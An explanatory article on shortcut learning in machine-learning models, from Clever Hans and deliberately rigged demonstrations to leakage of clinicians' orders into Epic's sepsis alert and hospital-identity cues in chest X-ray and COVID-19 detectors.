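# Shortcut learning in deployed machine-learning models, and what it shows about language models

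## What a shortcut is and how one is shown

Shortcut learning is a fault in which a machine-learning model gives right answers by relying on something that merely tends to accompany them. Developers train a model on many examples with known answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match those answers. Usually nobody specifies which properties of the examples should matter. If most X-rays of sick patients in the training data come from one hospital and carry its mark, a model can score well by detecting the mark, but its score will fall at a hospital whose X-rays lack the mark. Researchers have found this fault in medical software, image classifiers, text filters and chat models.

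A feature is any property of the input that can affect the model's output. The intended feature is the one the designers wanted the model to use, here the condition of the lungs. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the right answer that holds in the training data but not in general. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses a spurious correlation instead of the intended feature.

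The best-known precedent is Clever Hans, a horse that tapped out the answers to sums with a hoof. Wilhelm von Osten, a German schoolteacher, exhibited him in the early 1900s, and in 1904 a commission of 13 people reported that it had found no trickery. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes the controlled trials that followed. When Pfungst held up number cards that nobody present could see, Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 trials. When the questioner knew the number, Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials. In another series, two people each whispered one number to Hans, so that neither knew the total, and he got 3 of 31 sums right. When the questioner knew the total, he got 29 of 31 right. Pfungst traced the difference to posture. After asking, a questioner leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. At the right count, the questioner's head jerked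 up almost imperceptibly, and Hans stopped. The question was the intended feature, but Hans relied on the head movement, which worked as long as the questioner knew the answer and stood in view.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave one account of many scattered machine-learning cases. In its simplest demonstration, a small neural network (a model built from layers of connected arithmetic units) was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily sorted new pictures that followed this pattern. When the shapes appeared in other places, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned a rule about position. At least three rules fit the training pictures: they could be sorted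 by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. People who look at the task assume the rule is shape, but nothing in the data favors it over the others.

Overfitted rules, shortcuts and intended rules differ in which tests they pass. A same-source test uses held-out data collected in the same way as the training data. A shifted test uses data in which the correlation the shortcut relies on is absent or reversed. An overfitted rule, which amounts to memorizing the training examples, fails even the same-source test. A shortcut passes the same-source test but fails the shifted one, and the intended rule passes both.

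### Cows and camels

Bell and Wang (2024) retell a stock example in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, about a classifier for photographs of cows and camels. Suppose the training set has 500 photographs of each animal, and that 95% of the cow photographs show grass and 95% of the camel photographs show sand. (The percentages are invented.) The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" gets 475 of each right, or 95%. It also scores about 95% on held-out photographs from the same source, because they have the same mixture of backgrounds. It scores 0% on cows standing on sand, and 50%, the same as chance, when half of each animal's photographs show grass and half show sand.

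The accuracy of a rule that judges by the background equals the share of photographs in which the background fits the animal. A second rule, which judges by the animal itself, is wrong one time in ten, whatever the background.

| Test photographs | Rule that reads the background | Rule that reads the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training set | 95% | 90% |
| Backgrounds evenly mixed | 50% | 90% |
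| Cows on sand only | 0% | 90% |

A developer who had only the first row would choose the background rule.

### Four meanings of "spurious"

The phrase "in general" in the definition calls for a judgment, and researchers differ on it. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other and the link is explained by chance or a third variable. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight, which both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, so a causal definition would call their correlation spurious, even though the brightness of the night predicts the tide fairly well. A causal definition is also hard to apply, since a fixed set of photographs rarely shows what causes what.

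Bell and Wang analyzed 65 machine-learning publications and found that researchers call a correlation spurious for four reasons: the feature is irrelevant to the task, the link does not generalize to new data, a human would not use it, or using it does harm. The correlation between grass and cows in photographs is arguably spurious for the first three reasons, which is why the example seems so clear. Other cases are less clear because a correlation can be spurious by some of these criteria but not others.

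Which features are relevant depends on how the task is defined. ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, includes a picture of an angler posing with a tench, a freshwater fish. ImageNet has a label for the tench but none for "angler", so the person counts as irrelevant background, although anyone describing the picture would start with him. Whether a feature generalizes depends on which changes in conditions are considered, because every correlation fails under some conceivable change, and Bell and Wang complain that papers seldom specify the changes. Human-likeness is a doubtful standard in medicine, where people often hope that a model will use signs that doctors miss. People also rely on context to some degree. Geirhos and colleagues note that people recognize objects faster in expected surroundings, though their recognition worsens much less than that of networks when those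 surroundings are missing.

A pattern can be harmful even if it still predicts accurately on new data. Amazon developed a tool for screening job applicants, trained it on résumés that came mostly from men, and found that it marked women down. That pattern might well have held in the next year's hiring decisions if the same people had made them. The pattern is objectionable because it is unjust, and a test of accuracy on new hiring data would not necessarily have exposed it.

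Generalization is the easiest of the four to measure. Once the testers specify the new conditions, anyone can collect data under them and count the errors.

### Why training finds shortcuts

Training minimizes average error over the training examples, so a model can learn to rely on any feature that lowers that average. In the cow data, the background alone is enough to classify 950 of the 1,000 photographs correctly, and only the 50 exceptions push training toward other features. Geirhos and colleagues add that cross-entropy, the error measure developers most often use for classification, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

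The order in which a network learns patterns also matters. Networks are usually trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly takes a small batch of examples and adjusts every internal number, or weight, to reduce the error on that batch. Networks trained this way tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, which researchers call simplicity bias. What counts as simple depends partly on the network's design. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position in a picture, could not have learned the position rule for stars and moons.

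In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove that training favors a shortcut in one simplified case. Each input is a list of *d* numbers, each +1 or −1. The right answer is *y* = −*x*₁*x*₂, the "exclusive or" (XOR) of the first two numbers, which equals +1 when they differ and −1 when they agree. Neither number alone gives any information about *y*, so the network has to combine them. The third number, *x*₃, is the spurious feature. It equals *y* in a share 1 − λ of the examples and −*y* in the remaining share λ. The remaining numbers are noise. Setting λ = 0.05 gives the same proportions as in the cow and camel photographs, with *x*₃ corresponding to the background and the first two numbers together corresponding to the animal.

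The theorem covers a two-layer network. As *d* grows, its accuracy approaches 100% on the examples where *x*₃ fits the answer and 0% on those where it does not, so the network ends up with the pure shortcut. This takes roughly as much training data as the same kind of network would need to learn the XOR rule if *x*₃ carried no information.

The proof follows two quantities through training. Let *s* be the size of a weight on *x*₃, *g* the size of the part that computes XOR, θ the size of the weights at the start and η the size of a training step. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, one early step changes them as follows:

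- *s* grows by about η(*s* + θ);
- *g* grows by at most about η(*g* + θ/√*d*).

Both therefore grow at each step by an amount proportional to their current size, plus a constant. The constant is √*d* times larger for *s*, or 100 times larger when *d* is 10,000, so the shortcut gets a large head start before either quantity affects the other. Once the network answers the majority of examples correctly and with confidence, those examples produce almost no error and so barely change the network. The growth of *g* is then multiplied by about e^(−*m*), where *m* measures the confidence of the answers based on *x*₃. As *m* rises, the network almost stops learning XOR.

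The result rests on strong assumptions. The network is tiny by current standards, its initial weights are small, the batches are large, and each step uses fresh examples. The most restrictive condition is that λ must be much smaller than 1/log *d*, so the share of exceptions must shrink toward zero as the inputs get longer. The result therefore doesn't cover a fixed share, such as 5% of cows on sand. The first half of the argument, up to the point where the network depends entirely on *x*₃, does hold for a fixed share. Whether that dependence lasts is an open question, but simulations suggest that it need not. With *d* = 100 and a larger share of exceptions, several units of the network learned XOR around step 500 and the network came to classify both groups correctly, although other units still computed the shortcut.

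In an idealized calculation for a single unit, the XOR part grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the fraction of examples that are exceptions. This rate is 0.28 when λ is 5% and 0.09 when λ is 1%, so making the exceptions five times rarer slows the learning of the intended rule about threefold.

Besides simplicity, the strength of the shortcut and how often it agrees with the intended signal affect which of the two a model learns faster at first. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyzes another simple model, in which the shortcut grows faster at the start exactly when β_s(2α − 1) > β_c. β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and the intended signal, and α is the share of examples in which the two agree. If the background agrees with the animal in 95% of examples, 2α − 1 is 0.9, so the background grows faster at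 the start if its signal is more than about 1.1 times as strong as the animal's. If backgrounds are evenly mixed (α = 0.5), 2α − 1 is zero and the shortcut never grows faster at the start.

A bias toward the dominant feature can even help a model if that feature is the intended one. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) added a pixel that indicated the right answer to pictures of handwritten digits, then compared SGD with Muon, a newer training method that learns several features at the same time. On test pictures where the pixel no longer gave the right answer, SGD did better than Muon if the pixel had been faint in training and worse if it had been bright.

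### Three kinds of evidence

A model that relies on a shortcut can still score high on test data from the same source as its training data, so researchers need other ways to detect shortcuts. They mostly use tests on shifted data, counterfactual edits and attribution maps, which differ considerably in what they can prove.

Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, ran a shifted test on a classifier trained to tell newsgroup messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. Headers and authors' names in the message collection reveal the topic. The classifier scored 94.0% on held-out messages but 57.3% on web pages about the two subjects, 819 for each. A second classifier, trained after many of the revealing features were deleted by hand, scored lower on the messages (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so choosing by the same-source test would have meant picking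 the classifier that was less accurate on the web pages.

The second classifier also shows the limits of such evidence. It still lost almost 20 points after much of the giveaway material was gone, and the scores alone do not show whether leftover cues caused the loss or whether web pages are simply a different kind of text from forum messages. A drop on a shifted test shows that a score does not carry over to new conditions. It identifies the reason only if the two data sets differ in a single respect, as they would if someone evened out the backgrounds in cow and camel photographs and changed nothing else. If a model passes, the test shows only that it does not depend on the features the testers thought to vary.

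A counterfactual edit changes only the suspected feature of an input, to see whether the output changes. Pfungst did this with his own posture. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but stayed bent forward until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six trials of this sort gave similar results. There is no better evidence of whether a given feature affects a given output. But such an edit does not show how much of the model's overall accuracy depends on the feature, or whether the model uses other shortcuts. An effect on the output also does not make a feature spurious, since replacing the cow with a camel should change the answer.

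Edits go wrong when they change more than the experimenter intended. A new background pasted behind a cow may leave an outline around the animal, and the model may react to the outline. Pfungst faced the same problem when he put blinders on Hans, because the horse might fail simply from disliking them. With large blinders on, Hans got 2 of 35 answers right when he could not see the questioner. He was right in 89% of 56 trials when he could see the questioner while still wearing the blinders, so discomfort could not explain the failures.

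An attribution map marks the parts of an input that contributed most to a particular output. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, varies parts of an input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. This model approximates the classifier only for inputs close to the original. If a map highlights the snow in a photograph, that indicates the region affected the output. The map does not show whether the snow's whiteness, texture or position was responsible, or whether the same would hold for another photograph. Maps are therefore useful for identifying possible shortcuts, which researchers can then check by editing inputs or testing the model on shifted data.

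Researchers can also check the test itself with little effort by measuring how well a program does without access to the intended feature. Geirhos and colleagues mention programs that answer questions about a film without access to the film. Success proves that the test offers a shortcut, but not that any particular model takes it. For doubtful cases, they suggest a default adapted from a 1903 rule of animal psychology, which is that researchers should not credit a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would adequately explain its score. This default only assigns the burden of proof, so it cannot replace a test.

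### Which famous examples are real

The most widely repeated examples of shortcut learning are of several kinds, which retellings tend to blur. Some involve deployed systems, which people outside the research team bought or used, and whose failures can hurt someone directly. Others involve research models that were built to perform the task but were never used outside the laboratory. Still others are demonstrations that researchers built to show a shortcut, and at least one example appears never to have happened.

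| Example | Standing | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital alert for sepsis | Deployed system | Label leakage: its input held information that existed only because doctors already suspected the illness |
| Pneumonia detector for chest X-rays | Research model | It learned to recognize hospitals and did poorly on scans from new ones |
| Stars and moons | Deliberate demonstration | Researchers tied each shape to fixed positions in the picture |
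| Huskies and wolves | Deliberate demonstration | Researchers chose training photographs so that snow gave the answer away |
| Army tank detector | Legend | Nobody has produced a primary source |

Ribeiro and colleagues built their classifier of wolves and huskies to fail. They picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, and they write that they trained "this bad classifier intentionally". On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. This is the example that people most often misreport. In the popular version, the makers were surprised to find that their neural network was detecting snow.

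The experiment involved 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. They saw ten of the classifier's predictions, two of them wrong, first without attribution maps and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who named snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. This is fair evidence that maps can help people notice a flaw, at least when the flaw is a single thing with an everyday name. Because the training data was rigged, the experiment doesn't show how often classifiers go wrong without such rigging.

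The tank story has no such experiment behind it. An army, usually the American one, is said to have trained a neural network to find tanks in photographs, then discovered that it had learned to detect the weather instead. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, by the essayist Gwern, collects dozens of versions that contradict one another. The tanks were photographed under cloud in some versions and in sunshine in others. In other versions, the network relied on the angle of the shadows or on how a laboratory developed two rolls of film, and in several the task was to tell American tanks from Russian ones. The earliest printed versions in the collection date from 1992, when Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus already called the story a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus also told it in a book published that year, without calling it a legend. In *Detecting Tanks*, Jeff Kaufman describes his own search for a source.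 He found a promising set of images but ruled it out because the story had appeared in print too early for those images to be its source.

In a real project in 1962 and 1963, Laveen Kanal and colleagues at Philco-Ford worked on recognizing tanks in aerial photographs for the US Army. Kanal recalled in 1991 that the method worked well enough for the sponsoring agency to classify the final reports. His 1964 paper with a colleague mentions no embarrassing failure, and an earlier report from the project describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness from the images, which would have made sunshine a poor cue. Gwern thinks the legend probably grew out of a speculative question Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. Gwern accepts that biased data sets are a real problem, but argues that the tank story exaggerates it and advises writers to use documented cases instead.

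## A hospital sepsis alert that followed the doctors' orders

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It contributes to about a third of deaths in US hospitals. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague and doctors often miss them. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for patients' records, released a program meant to warn staff before sepsis sets in. The program, called the Epic sepsis model, uses a patient's record to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. Each hospital picks the score that triggers an alert, and Epic suggested one between 5 and 8. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

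The model is a penalized logistic regression, one of the simplest tools in machine learning. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk. "Penalized" means that training discourages large weights. Epic set the weights using records from three health care organizations it has not named. In the Healthcare IT News interview *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the director said the model uses 50 inputs, including laboratory results, vital signs, earlier hospital visits and medication orders.

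Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) reported an early independent test of the model, covering 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it sent alerts for 18% of hospitalizations, according to a summary by NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute. These results showed that the model performed poorly at Michigan, but they did not show what its scores depended on.

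### How a doctor's suspicion gets into the score

Suppose a doctor sees a feverish patient at 2:00, suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at 2:10. The order goes into the record and, when the model recalculates at 2:20, raises the patient's score above the threshold and triggers an alert. At 3:05 the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A study that measures the time from the alert to the formal criteria will count this as 45 minutes of warning, even though the doctor ordered antibiotics ten minutes before the alert.

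This is label leakage, because the order is in the record only if a doctor already suspects sepsis. The leak creates a shortcut: the model is meant to use the patient's physical state, but it can score well by using the doctor's reaction to it. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, Jenna Wiens, the computer scientist who led the later Michigan study, says she suspects that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis".

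Epic's definition of sepsis probably made the problem worse. NHLBI notes that it was based on treatment and care for sepsis. If a training example counts as sepsis because doctors treated it as sepsis, training rewards the model for predicting treatment, and an antibiotic order predicts treatment very well.

### Moving the cut-off back to the first order

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured how accurate the scores were before doctors acted. They studied 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan's academic medical center from October 2018 to December 2020. Sepsis, by either of two official US definitions, occurred in 3,766 of them (4.9%). The model was running throughout that period, so these were the scores the hospital's alert system had used.

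For each patient with sepsis, the researchers found when staff first ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (a test for microbes in the blood) or a lactate measurement (a blood test that helps show how badly the tissues are affected). They compared the model's performance at three cut-off times, using each patient's highest score before the cut-off because a single high score is enough to set off an alert. Their main measure was the AUROC, the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, which would be 0.5 if the model were guessing.

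| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first order for a test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The 0.87 includes scores from after the patient had met the definition of sepsis, so it is little evidence that the model could predict sepsis. Most evaluations use the second cut-off. At the third, the model did no better than guessing. The 5% in the last column is about the share of all hospitalizations that involved sepsis, so a doctor learned almost nothing from an alert at that stage.

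The second and third cut-offs differ so much because doctors usually act before the formal criteria are met. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, at least one of the orders came first. When doctors ordered antibiotics, they did so a median of 55 minutes before the criteria were met. US quality rules encourage this by rewarding hospitals for treating suspected sepsis early.

Kamran and colleagues also tested each kind of order separately. The AUROC was 0.53 using scores from before the first blood culture order and 0.61 using scores from before the first order for fluids, close to the starting value of 0.62. This difference fits the proposed mechanism, because doctors tend to order a blood culture when they strongly suspect sepsis. Fewer than a third of the sepsis cases had an order for fluids, and it typically came around the time the patient met the criteria.

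### Leaked suspicion or too little data

Earlier predictions are harder because the record holds less information, so even a model without leakage would do worse. At the time of the first order, patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on file, compared with 79 when they met the criteria.

Kamran and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by dividing patients into five groups according to the number of orders on file. In every group, the model did worse on predictions made before treatment began than on predictions made before the patient met the sepsis criteria. But the gap narrowed as the number of orders grew, which suggests that scarce data explains part of it.

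They also built a baseline model, another penalized logistic regression, that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits but no orders. It scored 0.60 before the sepsis criteria were met, close to the Epic model's 0.62, and 0.51 before the first order. Its score fell by 0.09, compared with 0.15 for the Epic model. By this rough measure, more than half of the Epic model's fall would have happened to a model that didn't use orders, and the remaining 0.06 points to leakage. The researchers similarly conclude that the fall probably came from both causes.

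An AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing, which may be because the study used each patient's highest score. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, while the others stayed a median of 86 hours and so probably had many more scores. The same problem affected the baseline model, so the comparison between the two models is more informative than either figure alone.

Kamran and colleagues worked from the scores and offered the role of antibiotic orders as a hypothesis, so their evidence that the alert came too late to help with diagnosis at Michigan is stronger than their evidence that particular orders drove the scores. A counterfactual edit that deleted the antibiotic order from a record would give more direct evidence of the order's effect. For a logistic regression, that effect can be calculated without an experiment, because the weight on an input determines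 how much the input adds to the total.

Michigan was also a difficult place for the model. In *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, Malcom describes a comparison of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once.

### A correlation that holds everywhere but arrives late

The link between doctors' orders and sepsis is strong and would hold at any hospital with competent doctors, so testing the model on a new hospital's records, the usual kind of shifted test, might not reveal the shortcut. The correlation fails before the doctor has decided what to order, which is the only time an early warning is useful. Kamran and colleagues made a shifted test out of the hospital's ordinary data by discarding every score after the first order. Pfungst had tested Clever Hans in a similar way, by arranging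 for the questioner not to know the answer.

The case also shows that models simpler than neural networks can learn shortcuts. This model doesn't learn its own features. It only assigns weights to inputs that people chose, and if one of those inputs reflects the answer, training will give it weight. Developers could have prevented much of the problem by checking whether each input would be in the record by the time the alert was supposed to help.

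The Michigan figures measure the alert's accuracy and do not show whether it harmed anyone. Kamran and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms can teach staff to ignore alerts and lead to unnecessary antibiotics, and that patients who have sepsis but score low may get less attention.

### Epic's reply

Epic responded to the 2021 study by arguing that doctors recognize many septic patients on their own and that the model is meant for the harder cases. The company told TechTarget that the model would likely have identified 183 patients in the study whom doctors might otherwise have missed, or about 7% of the study's 2,552 sepsis cases.

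Its spokesperson responded to the 2024 study by telling Becker's Hospital Review that hospitals using the same model had reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and antibiotics given about 40 minutes sooner, without greater use of antibiotics overall. The mortality figure comes from a before-and-after study that identified sepsis by billing codes. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, consider the figure prone to bias. A hospital that starts a campaign against sepsis tends to diagnose milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if no patient fares better.

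Better evidence for Epic comes from a randomized trial in the emergency department of MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland. Patients whose doctors and pharmacists saw the alert received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of the hospital than patients under usual care. This is compatible with the Michigan result, because doctors often suspect sepsis before they treat it. Lactate was the first order in 47.1% of the Michigan sepsis cases, and antibiotics were first in only 23.7%. Even an alert that only reflected a doctor's suspicion could shorten the delay by notifying a pharmacist. That explanation of the MetroHealth result is a guess, and another study, which Kamran and colleagues cite, found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

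Researchers at Northwell Health, a hospital system in New York, later pooled external tests of several Epic tools. The sepsis model's average AUROC was 0.65, below the range Epic had reported. Epic replied in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that most of those tests were of its first-generation models.

### The second version

Epic began work on a replacement in February 2021 and released it in 2022. The company told Becker's Hospital Review that it had switched to Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. The new model is a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before it, and hospitals can train it on their own patients. Its inputs still include medication data, in the form of drugs that staff have administered. By Epic's count, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used the new model as of August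 2025, and more than 100 organizations still used the original.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of the new version so far. It covers 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, each of which had trained the model on its own records. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for scores from before the patient met the sepsis criteria. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03 at each site, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Among the septic patients whom the model flagged, the median warning time before the doctors' first order ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across the sites. At Michigan, one of the four systems, the new model's AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.80, while the old model's had fallen from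 0.62 to 0.47 in the earlier study. The two studies used different definitions and patients, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that the new model depends much less on doctors' orders.

Dutta and colleagues ran the new model silently at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system, so that no alert could influence the doctors. Over 198,494 visits, the AUROC under the Sepsis-3 definition was 0.89, and it did not fall when they kept only scores from before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotics. They conclude that the model does not perform significantly worse before treatment. But when they kept only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC dropped to 0.75. In the same test, a second measure rose from 0.24 to 0.38, and that measure tends to rise with the share of septic patients in the sample. The restriction may therefore have changed the mix of patients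 as well as the timing, in which case the drop is not clear evidence of leakage.

The mix of patients also affects the headline figures. About two-thirds of the visits in that study were by people who went home from the emergency department. Few of them had sepsis, and they are relatively easy to tell apart from very ill patients. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75.

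False alarms remain common. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged in the four-system study had sepsis. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new version without local training at three hospitals near Boston. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when they tested how well each hour's score predicted sepsis within the next eight hours. Many hospitals silence further alerts for eight hours after each one to spare their staff. Doing this lowered the AUROC to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed later correct ones. These drops come from how researchers count and how hospitals use the alerts, so they are not evidence of a shortcut.

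The definition of sepsis still depends partly on what doctors do. Under Sepsis-3, as researchers compute it from records, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if staff ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their 2026 analysis therefore leaves out sepsis that nobody treated. The results of Dutta and colleagues are somewhat reassuring, because the model also did well (0.94) under a US definition that dates onset by vital signs and organ damage, and it did only slightly worse before cultures and antibiotics. But under Sepsis-3, a patient whose sepsis every doctor missed would count as not having it, and a correct alert for that patient would count as a false alarm.

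## X-ray and skin-lesion classifiers that read marks and hospital signs

Medical images show more than the patient's body. An X-ray can show tubes and wires, the metal token that a technician places in the corner to mark left or right, and the contrast typical of one manufacturer's machine. These details are often correlated with illness. Staff tend to X-ray very sick patients in bed with a portable machine, while healthier people walk to a fixed machine in the radiology department or an outpatient clinic. When developers pool such images for training, the data contains many features that accompany a disease but are not signs of it.

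### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The tube is easy to see on an X-ray, while the pneumothorax can be subtle, so a model can do well on labeled X-rays by detecting tubes. But the drain is there only because a doctor has already found the pneumothorax, so this is label leakage, as with the antibiotic orders in the sepsis alert. The patients who most need a detector are those without a drain.

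Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, measured the difference in a detector trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the clinical center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed were in patients without drains. He then labeled the test set's pneumothorax cases by whether a drain was present, and 80% had one. The AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The overall figure therefore mostly reflected cases that were already treated and usually harmless, rather than the untreated ones that can kill.

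Patients with and without drains may differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't prove that the detector relied on the drain. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides more direct evidence. Earlier researchers had found that pneumothorax detectors performed differently on men and women, and drains were not equally common in the two sexes in the X-ray collections this paper examined. The gap between the sexes was clear when the researchers kept the natural mix of drains (p < 0.001), but not significant when they balanced the data by drain (p > 0.1). They attribute a large part of the original gap to the drain shortcut, although the nonsignificant result doesn't rule out a smaller gap with another cause.

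As with the sepsis alert, testing the detector at another hospital might not expose the problem, because doctors there use drains too. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues had already warned in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018) that such a model might wrongly clear patients in an emergency department because they had no drain yet.

### Pneumonia detectors at three hospital systems

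The main experiment by Zech and colleagues concerned a cue that does vary between hospitals. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana, and trained convolutional networks to detect pneumonia. The disease appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but in 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The software that labeled them also counted cases where a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

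A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUROC of 0.931 on held-out images from the two hospitals combined, but 0.733 on the NIH images alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone. AUROC measures how often a patient with pneumonia is ranked above a patient without it, and the combined score can exceed both others because it also compares patients from different hospitals. In nearly three-quarters of all the pairs in the combined test set, the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the patient without it is from NIH, so recognizing the hospital is enough to rank them correctly. In about a quarter, both patients come from the same hospital, and a guess is right half the time. Recognizing the hospital and guessing otherwise would therefore give an AUROC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues got 0.861 with a rule that ranked patients by hospital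 and ignored the X-rays.

In Indiana, the network scored 0.815, while networks trained on only one hospital's images scored 0.725 and 0.756. Combining the data therefore made the same-source score misleading but did not obviously make the detector worse for a new hospital. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the 3,807 images showed pneumonia.

Zech and colleagues then trained a separate network to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from. It was correct for 99.95% of the NIH images, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images and 95.59% of the Indiana images. The metal left-right tokens helped, but they were not necessary. When the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. Differences in image processing or compression may have left traces across the whole image.

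Even if a network can recognize the hospital, a pneumonia detector may not use that information. To test whether it does, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how many of those cases came from each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
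|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became a better predictor of pneumonia, the same-source score rose and the Indiana score fell. Because the researchers held the number of patients and the overall pneumonia rate constant, this is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut. The size of the drop in Indiana is less certain, because the 95% confidence interval for the lowest score there, 0.641, runs from 0.552 to 0.730 and overlaps the interval for the balanced set.

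Training and using a detector at a single hospital might not avoid the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images with inverted colors. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so knowing which machine took an X-ray helped predict the diagnosis. The researchers noticed the difference in machines only when they looked through the images afterward.

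### COVID-19 detectors trained on two separate sources

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups built detectors for the disease even though few X-rays of infected patients were available. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) found that many groups had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another. Any consistent difference between the sources therefore predicted the label perfectly.

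DeGrave and colleagues built a similar data set from 408 positive images that others had gathered from scientific papers and websites, with the NIH's chest X-rays as negatives. They trained networks on it in the same way as the published detectors. The networks did well on held-out images but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. They also trained networks on the Spanish images, expecting fewer shortcuts because one research team had published both the positives and the negatives, all from the same region. Those networks also did poorly on the first data set. The Spanish negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, over different periods, so the two groups could still differ in how staff took the images.

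DeGrave and colleagues checked several other possible reasons for the drop in scores. Simpler models showed the same drop, as did networks trained with a simpler set of labels. The drop also persisted when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They checked this because a positive laboratory test had been enough for the Spanish images, so the images from scientific papers might have shown more obvious disease.

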